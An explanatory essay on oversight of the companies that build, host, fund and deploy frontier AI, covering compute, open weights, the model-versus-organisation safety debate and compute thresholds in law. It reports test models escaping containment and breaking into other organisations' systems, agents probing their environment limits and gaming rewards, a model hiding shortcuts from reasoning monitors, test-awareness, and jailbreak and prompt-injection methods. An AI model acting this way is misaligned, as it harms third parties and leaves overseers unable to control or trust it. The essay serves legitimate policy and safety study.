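# Oversight of the Organisations That Build, Deploy and Fund Advanced AI

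## The organisations behind an AI system and the usual ways of making its model safe

Every chatbot or coding agent runs on a model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that a company has tuned on data until the model produces useful text, code or actions. Most work on AI safety focuses on the model. Researchers train it to behave well, test what it can do and put safeguards around it, an approach called model-centred safety. Oversight of organisations focuses on the companies and institutions behind the model, including the developer that trains it, the firms that supply chips and data centres, the owners and lenders who finance the work, and the deployers that offer the model to users. People in the field disagree about how far safety is a property of a model at all.

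The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, describes them as the most capable of a wider class, foundation models, which take a great deal of data and computing power to build and can serve many applications. This expense is why so many other organisations support each developer.

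### Training a model and running it

Developers use computing power, or compute, mainly for training and inference. Training means adjusting a model's weights, which a developer does for each new version. Inference means running the finished model, which happens each time somebody sends a request.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A very large training run might take 10^26 of them. An Nvidia H100, the chip that researchers often use as a yardstick, can perform at most 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. At that rate, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand would need just under six days, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

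Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times as many as two years before. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute on inference and half on research and training. For 2024, Epoch AI found that most of the research compute went to experiments and a minority to final training runs. A test of the released model therefore examines the last product of a long internal process.

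### From chip to user

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a convenient example for tracing the chain of organisations behind an AI system, because Anthropic has since filed a prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public.

The chain starts with the chip designers. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Designers mostly outsource manufacturing, above all to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Every leading AI chip "still runs through its factories", the market analyst Zavier Wong said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). TSMC held 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung, in second place, held 5.9 per cent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits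 record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Anthropic has disclosed that TSMC could not always meet demand. When chips run short, whoever allocates them influences which developers can grow.

Cloud providers own the data centres and rent them out. Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses. Even if it leaves capacity idle, its contracts require it to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by the end of 2033, Amazon $110 billion by the end of 2036, and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The same three companies sell Claude to their own customers, bill them and keep a fee. These sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. So a cloud provider could, in principle, deny computing power to the developer or the model to a customer.

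Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has put in about $18 billion for an economic stake of roughly 9 per cent, and Google about $23 billion for at least 6.6 per cent. Their shares carry economic rights but no votes. The newsletter writer thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on normal matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. In his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Any influence Amazon and Google have probably comes less from their shares than from Anthropic's need for their data centres.

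Lenders supply another large part of the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces a deal in which funds managed by Apollo, an investment firm, led a group that committed $34.5 billion of debt to a special-purpose company. That company buys racks of Google's TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the racks, and Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into service, covers shortfalls on $30 billion of the debt up to a limit. Such lenders have a strong interest in whether Anthropic can pay but no obvious interest in how it tests its models.

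The developer decides what to train, how to test it and in what form to release it. In June, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a second pair of models, released in the same way in September.

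The deployer is the organisation that puts the developer's model to use. Box, a company that stores and manages business documents, offers Fable 5 inside its product. Anthropic made the model, Amazon hosts it, and Box decides where it appears in the product, so a person can ask the model about a contract without dealing with Anthropic.

Governments can intervene anywhere along this chain. According to a third-party archive, Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), the software executive Jan Karstens recalled that the order was to block foreign nationals, and that the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. ITPro also cites a poll of 500 US executives,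 which found that 47 per cent of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service.

### How few organisations there are

The number of frontier developers depends on the measure used. Five American developers had the most compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates of their chip fleets, given below, have wide ranges because developers rarely disclose which chips they have.

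| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Source of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly parent company |
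| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly parent company |

The number of frontier developers is higher when counted by capability. In March 2025 Bommasani and colleagues named frontier models from eight companies, three of them Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) likewise counts a developer with less compute as a frontier developer if its models are competitive worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet their best models are only months behind.

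Ownership of the hardware is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its more tentative estimate, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is that the five developers in the table probably used less than half of the total, with the rest going to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other uses. The five developers' share is likely to rise. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that its spending is growing fourfold a year.

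The field is small. Six companies signed the White House's voluntary safety accord on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the chip designer Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Hosted, open-weight and internal use

A developer can release a model in two ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them.

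Open weights have advantages. A hospital, for example, could run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and the supplier could not change or withdraw it. But nobody can recall a published copy. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute points out that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, and that someone who has the weights can often easily reverse the refusals a developer has trained into a model.

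How much this matters depends on how far open models trail hosted ones. The lag has averaged four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and was six to seven months for cyber skills in October. Epoch AI also reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

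Developers also use models inside their own companies before or without public release, which is called internal deployment. This use is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. An evaluation in the week before release comes too late to prevent any harm that internal use has already done.

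### Three ways of making a model safe

Alignment training comes after the first, largest phase of training. The developer trains the model further on examples and ratings of good conduct, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. To see what this adds, testers can compare the finished model with a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, in a test of whether a model would run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version was far from able to run one on its own, and the fully trained model refused. The training therefore held in the situations the testers tried, but the model could behave differently in others. The comparison also requires the developer to keep a helpful-only copy on its computers, and it relies on its security to keep the copy there.

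An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In a careful study of open-weight models, AISI gave each model 70 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each, and also tested the models in simulated networks. One network test was a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, and it would take a human expert some 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the tasks and from just under seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

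AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks had no defenders, that the study covered only cyber skills, and that its staff did not try every technique for getting the most out of the open models, so the scores probably slightly understate what those models can do. Tests of what a model tends to do are harder to design, because the tester has to guess which situations might lead it to misbehave. Anthropic's automated assessment of Mythos 5 found a low level of misbehaviour such as deception, similar to that of an earlier model, and Anthropic expected the same of Fable 5 because the two share one underlying model. A low rate is good evidence of how a model behaves in the scenarios tested, but it gives a regulator little evidence of how the model will behave in the systems customers connect it to next year.

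Safeguards are measures applied around the model while it is in use. Developers screen requests and answers with filters, watch accounts for signs of misuse, restrict some versions to vetted customers, and write a system prompt, which is standing instructions that software adds to every request. Anthropic found in July that the safety instructions on its own chat site made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the bare programming interface, which other companies' software uses. A deployer that uses this interface without adding its own instructions gets the weaker protection.

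Determined users can also get round safeguards. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 2* describes two common methods: jailbreaking, where a user finds wording that gets the model to give a forbidden answer, and prompt injection, where text that the model reads overrides the developer's instructions. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused some of AISI's cyber tasks but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

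### If the tests were good

Better tests would close some of these gaps but not all, because a test can measure a model accurately while the people running the test fail to contain the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

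Even if evaluations were accurate and every developer ran them, a company could still release a model despite an alarming result, to keep up with a rival. Its staff could have used the model for months before the test. Somebody could steal the weights. A deployer could connect the model to files and tools that no tester had considered, and a cloud provider could keep serving a customer whom the developer had banned. Which failures would remain even with good model tests, and who along the chain from chipmaker to deployer could prevent them?

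## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the organisation

Even a perfect test of a model would miss some harms, because in those cases the model does exactly what its developer intended. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general argument on them in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil.

### What a model cannot see

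Their argument runs as follows.

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the output, such as who will receive it and what will come with it.
2. The model usually lacks those facts, and a person with bad intentions can keep them from it.
3. The model therefore cannot tell a harmful request from an innocent one in the same words, so a developer can only train it to answer both or refuse both.
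4. Refusing both usually costs too much, because most people who make such requests have ordinary reasons.
5. The main defences against misuse therefore belong outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email, which might ask an employee to open an attachment before a deadline, as thousands of honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that drafts the text never sees. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all, so they would put the effort into email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They make the same argument about biology, where most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist could also use a model that never wrote anything false. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading stories 50 times as effective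 as false ones at raising vaccine hesitancy.

Narayanan and Kapoor restrict the claim mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents. They also make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anybody does with it, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce it. Intimate images of adults are a less clear case. A model cannot know whether the person shown consented, which fits the argument, yet many developers refuse all such requests, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the tradeoff is worthwhile. So the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, and the downside of a blanket refusal varies by field.

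Developers have since accepted that drawback in some fields, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Choosing trusted partners for the less restricted Mythos 5 establishes who is asking, which the model can't tell by itself. The second premise has also weakened a little since 2024, because an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) may work for hours among a company's files and have far more context than a chatbot answering one question. An attacker can still split a job into harmless-looking pieces, but the company that runs the service can look across an account's whole history. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor thought it easier to detect misuse afterwards than to build the judgement into the model.

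The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that aligning models is not useless, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. But O'Keefe asks a more practical question about where an intervention would do the most good against a given risk. Researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute found many of the criticisms of model-centred governance compelling, but complained that the field has no framework for choosing whether to intervene in data, models, applications or policies.

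Safety engineers in other industries usually start from the setting in which a system will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts the "downstream" safety of a self-driving car with "upstream" work on frontier models. Engineers assess the car against particular road layouts, speed limits and weather, while researchers working upstream ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

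Much depends on the deployer. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) gives the example of social media recommendation systems, which hold users' attention as the platforms intend but amplify polarisation and misinformation in the process. Such a system would pass a test of whether it works as designed. Terren's other example, a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, is weaker support. Anyone could have found that bias by submitting applications that differed only in the college, so a test of the model would catch it if the deployer ran one.

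### Abilities that appear after the test

Even where the danger does lie in a model's abilities, its testers may not see all of them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, make this argument from inside the industry, since most of them work at Google DeepMind. They use "model-level governance" for measures based on what a particular model can do, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, refusal training and protection of the weights. Such measures work if the developer can find and reduce dangerous capabilities before release. They weaken under three conditions:

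- Elicitation failure: developers find it harder to bring out, in testing, what the model will be able to do in other people's hands.
- Mitigation failure: developers find it harder to reduce the dangerous capabilities that they do bring out.
- Overhang cost: the expected harm from missing a capability goes up. (The overhang is the gap between what the tests showed and what somebody can get the model to do.)

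Goemans and colleagues focus on elicitation failure, which they trace to "non-model gains", meaning improvements in ability that come neither from pre-training (the first and largest phase of training) nor from the standard training that follows.

An inference gain comes from using more compute each time the model runs. One cited example is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini in this way. A systems gain comes from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools or sets several copies to work together. Google's Big Sleep, which paired a model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. An asset gain comes from something the testers do not have, such as classified data. Its size is very hard to estimate in advance, but in some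 research specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

These gains cost far less than training a frontier model, and once someone publishes how to build a scaffold, anyone can copy it. A developer can test the scaffolds its own staff think of, but customers will think of others.

A sceptic could answer that the base model still limits what a system can do, so controlling models at or near the frontier would control most of the danger. Big Sleep and many other well-known demonstrations ran on such models. Goemans and colleagues accept that the frontier model matters, but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability as cheaper models improve. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind hosted ones, which supports their reply.

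The implications for overseeing companies are less clear. Goemans and colleagues treat rules on organisations as a foundation for other measures. For example, a company might have to hold an extra review before it offers a model with longer reasoning time. But the scaffold that makes a model dangerous may come from a firm that has never trained a model, or from an anonymous user of open weights, and supervising the developer covers neither. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that such rules can favour established companies and become a paperwork exercise. So non-model gains are a good reason to doubt that testing the model is enough, but supervising developers in particular needs a separate justification.

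### Failures that no model test would find

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for overseeing the organisation by describing failures that could occur even if every model passed its tests. A developer might guard a powerful algorithmic secret badly, such as a training method that gets far more ability from the same compute, and a foreign adversary might steal it to build its own models. A company might fail to vet its staff, allowing an insider to sabotage the internal systems on which its safety depends. It might also quietly abolish the internal procedure that guarded against such failures.

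Another of their cases involves two models. One is a highly capable agent whose developer has kept it from learning dangerous, non-public facts about biological weapons. The other is much weaker but has learned some of those facts. Each might look acceptable on its own, but somebody with access to both could combine the first model's skill with the facts from the second.

Model evaluations do not cover theft, sabotage or an abolished procedure. The two models are harder to classify, because a tester could run them together and measure the result. But the tester would first have to know that the second model exists and that people inside the company can connect the two. That information is in the company's records and access rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model, and they would impose legal duties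 on companies that spend above a set amount on AI research.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, describes what he calls the Volkswagen problem. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Similarly, an inspector who tests the system a company hands over cannot tell from the test whether the company uses that system or a different one. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Brundage also warns that if outside checks start only at a product launch, the checkers may never see a model that the company uses only for its own research.

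### The containment incidents of 2026

These cases were mostly hypothetical, but in July and August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed real ones, in which models under test had reached other organisations' computers. All the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, in which testers have a model attack a simulated network. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that would block such attacks, to measure what the underlying model can do. The main protection for everyone else is then the isolation of the test environment, which is the responsibility of the organisation running the test.

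OpenAI's case was the most serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models bypassed the controls that should have kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of its own research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so a rule requiring testing before release would not have applied to it.

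That model was part of the cause. During one of the training runs behind it, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and training sometimes rewarded them for succeeding by unintended means, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. But some agents declined to join in.

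OpenAI's conduct explains at least as much. Its internal tests lacked some of the protections that its customers get. When it later measured how often a model would attack infrastructure in the same test, the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was also not running its monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

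Staff also had warnings. In late May, one team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen in May.

The hundredfold difference is probably the best evidence so far for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, although they were writing about misuse. The model's tendency to do harm depended heavily on what the company put around it. But the tendency was still there, and OpenAI has changed its alignment training as well as its security, so I would not treat the model and the organisation as rival explanations here.

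OpenAI's choice of rewards helped produce the tendency, and gaps in its monitoring and escalation left the behaviour unchecked for nearly eight weeks after a team first noticed it.

Anthropic's incidents began with a simpler mistake. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions said the models had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built it. More careful checks beforehand, or live monitoring of the logs, could have caught the mistake.

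The mistake was the same each time but the models differed, which allows a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its next step would be a real attack if the internet were real, then decided that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model broke in, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled experiment, but they suggest that the two companies' mistake made the break-ins possible and that the model affected how far each break-in went.

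On 30 July, Anthropic initially called its cyber incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic revised this view on 9 September and identified two recurring alignment problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. Recklessness here means a tendency to keep working at a task even when doing so could cause harm.

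Anthropic found evidence for bias by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 what the model had seen during the incident, piece by piece and without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79 per cent of the material to come from real systems, whereas the model had acknowledged this in 1 per cent of its actions during the incident. The July diagnosis had relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

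Meta has given a much less detailed account. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving its model internet access, and acknowledged that the model had then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson had promised a full retrospective. The August statement is too brief to show how much the model's own conduct contributed to the incident.

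On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own separate incident in an Irregular environment. One contractor had therefore exposed the models of three competing developers, a weakness that is easiest to spot by looking at the suppliers they share. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and urging federal containment requirements. Infosecurity Magazine notes that companies agreed in the September White House accord to ensure that their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.

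Government testers made a related mistake in late July, when AISI deliberately gave models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would. AISI told the models which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The others came from another developer's model, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies as Mythos 5. These counts do not show which model is worse, since they also depend on how many runs each had. AISI detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. The models went beyond the networks they had been given, but AISI had also not defined the limits of the riskiest permission, internet access.

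### A training error at Google

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

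Google made the mistake, but a better-run company that applied the same penalty on purpose could expect a similar problem, because penalising what a model writes can teach it to leave things out. Google now cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The episode also shows that a company's records can add to a test. A tester who read only the model's reasoning would have seen far fewer shortcuts and might have concluded that the training had worked. A tester with an independent way of counting shortcuts could have found the problem, as Google did. Somebody with the training records could have seen that the penalty was in the wrong place before testing the model. Google published both figures, but a less candid company could have published only the 61 per cent.

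### A careful company with a misaligned model

Suppose a company monitors its internal tests, acts on alerts, keeps good records and lets inspectors in. It could still train a model that has unintended aims but behaves well whenever somebody might be watching. If nobody knows how to detect such a model, a well-managed company will not find it either. This is the most serious objection to relying on oversight of organisations, because it applies even to the best-run company.

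METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, came close to this limit when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might engage in sabotage. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its confidence therefore rested partly on the model's record after release, even though Anthropic had cooperated and the reviewers were competent.

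That record was less clean than it looked. In January, before the release, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's system during a test and read one person's private information, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The model had tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test setup prevented it. Anthropic missed the incident in its first review and came across the transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR's investigation of the three other incidents.

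The discovery complicates the objection, though it does not overturn METR's verdict, which concerned catastrophic outcomes. A model had misbehaved and its developer had not noticed for seven months, but the evidence was in the developer's own files. Finding it required a wider search and an outside investigator's request for documents, but no advance in the science of detection.

Later models may leave less evidence. Thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reads Google's safety report as showing that the new model is much more aware of being tested, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

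Oversight of organisations can establish which models a company has, who uses them, what its training rewarded, whether its monitors cover internal tests, and whether the person who saw an alert had the power to stop the run. It cannot establish that a model has no hidden aims, but it can examine how the company acts while that is uncertain. In August, for example, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. An overseer could ask what evidence would be enough for the run to go ahead.

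Oversight that examines only an organisation's procedures will miss some of the causes of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Anthropic's change of mind shows why they need this access. In July, an inspector with full access to Anthropic's procedures could have confirmed the misconfiguration, but it took experiments on the model to show that the model's reasoning was biased.

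## Which organisations the rules should cover

A law on AI companies first has to identify them. The condition that decides who or what a law applies to is its trigger, and there are three main kinds:

- A model-based trigger depends on a property of a model, usually the compute its developer used to train it.
- A use-based trigger depends on what somebody does with an AI system, such as screening job applicants.
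- A company-based trigger depends on the organisation, for example its revenue or its yearly spending on AI research. Laws of this type are called entity-based regulation.

A law's trigger is separate from the duties it imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour company-based triggers, describe a design in which a single training run above 10^26 FLOP brings a developer under the law, and the duties then cover everything the developer does, including how it vets staff and guards its algorithms. California's law already works much like this. So a legislator who thinks safety depends on the whole organisation could still choose a FLOP-based trigger.

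The choice of threshold mainly affects newer, smaller or unusual companies, and how many of them a regulator has to supervise. It makes little difference to the largest developers. Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute in one quarter of 2026, would exceed almost any threshold now under discussion.

### Triggers that depend on use

Texas legislators considered a use-based bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that advertises a vacancy on social media, where the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Under the bill's wide definition of a decision, the company might have had to write an impact assessment just for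 posting the advertisement. They also think use-based rules come too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to tell.

A narrower definition would have dealt with the vacancy example, and use-based rules cover harms that rules on frontier developers do not, such as discrimination by a hiring tool that is far from the frontier. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, policy researchers who drew lessons from a series of workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, noted that discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly do not come from the most advanced systems. The two kinds of rule can also operate side by side. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would stop states from imposing their own reporting and audit duties on frontier developers but would still let states regulate deployers and users, according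 to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Laws on frontier developers leave out most of the companies in the supply chain. Under New York's law, a company that only uses, hosts, licenses or builds on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The law would therefore not cover Box, or a cloud provider in its role as host. Legislators still have to decide which developers to include, and they mostly choose between compute and money as the criterion.

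### Problems with counting compute

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. A later amendment added a minimum compute cost of $100 million. The 10^26 threshold was a rough way of picking out the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research showed that catastrophic risk begins there. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws use rough proxies all the time, but they think this one is poor and getting worse.

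Critics of compute thresholds for single models mainly cite o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released at about the time California's governor vetoed SB 1047. It works through a problem before answering, so part of its ability comes from compute used after training. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, yet it beat many frontier models at coding. A developer can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and a threshold for single models does not measure what they can do together.

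Reasoning models changed training as well. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Work after the first phase of training once took about 1 per cent of the compute. By mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to rise. The state laws now on the books count this compute, which answers part of the objection. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other items that are harder to classify:

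- the compute that a developer uses to generate artificial training data;
- the extra compute when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy;
- the compute of a model that keeps learning while people use it;
- a small model whose design came from a larger model that the law already covers.

Suppose a developer uses 4×10^25 FLOP to generate data and 7×10^25 to train a model on it. The developer exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if the compute used to generate the data counts. Two states with the same threshold could therefore disagree about whether the developer is covered, and the developer would have a reason to plan its work around the more lenient interpretation.

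Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments to avoid being reported. Regulators might respond by auditing companies' calculations of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would take up scarce staff time without making anybody safer.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. Only a handful exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Without regular updates to the threshold, a law written for a few companies would eventually cover many ordinary ones.

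### Why legislators still count it

The alternatives have problems too. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what legislators worry about, but nobody can measure those capabilities until training is under way. It would also give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. A trigger based on revenue would rely on figures that are available only after the year has ended.

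EU law relies on the fact that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU's compute threshold or of expecting to meet it, as PPC Land reports. A Trump administration executive order instead set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. An official can adjust a threshold quickly, but companies cannot plan around it until it is published.

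From 2027, *California SB 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Compute does well on advance notice and fairly well on verification. A training run of 10^26 FLOP keeps very many chips busy for days or weeks, so whoever rents out the chips will know roughly how much a customer used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also support compute on simplicity, noting that it combines the size of a model and the amount of data it is trained on in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission still calls it an imperfect proxy.

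The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities. A company's total chip time for a year is hard to hide, but the share that belongs to a particular model is much easier to dispute, and most of Ball and Ramakrishnan's difficult cases concern that share. A trigger that used the company's total training compute for the year would keep most of the verifiability and avoid many of the disputes. It would also be a company-based trigger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan mention total spending on compute as one option.

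### The thresholds in current laws and proposals

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Such a developer has additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework, if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two numerical thresholds. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

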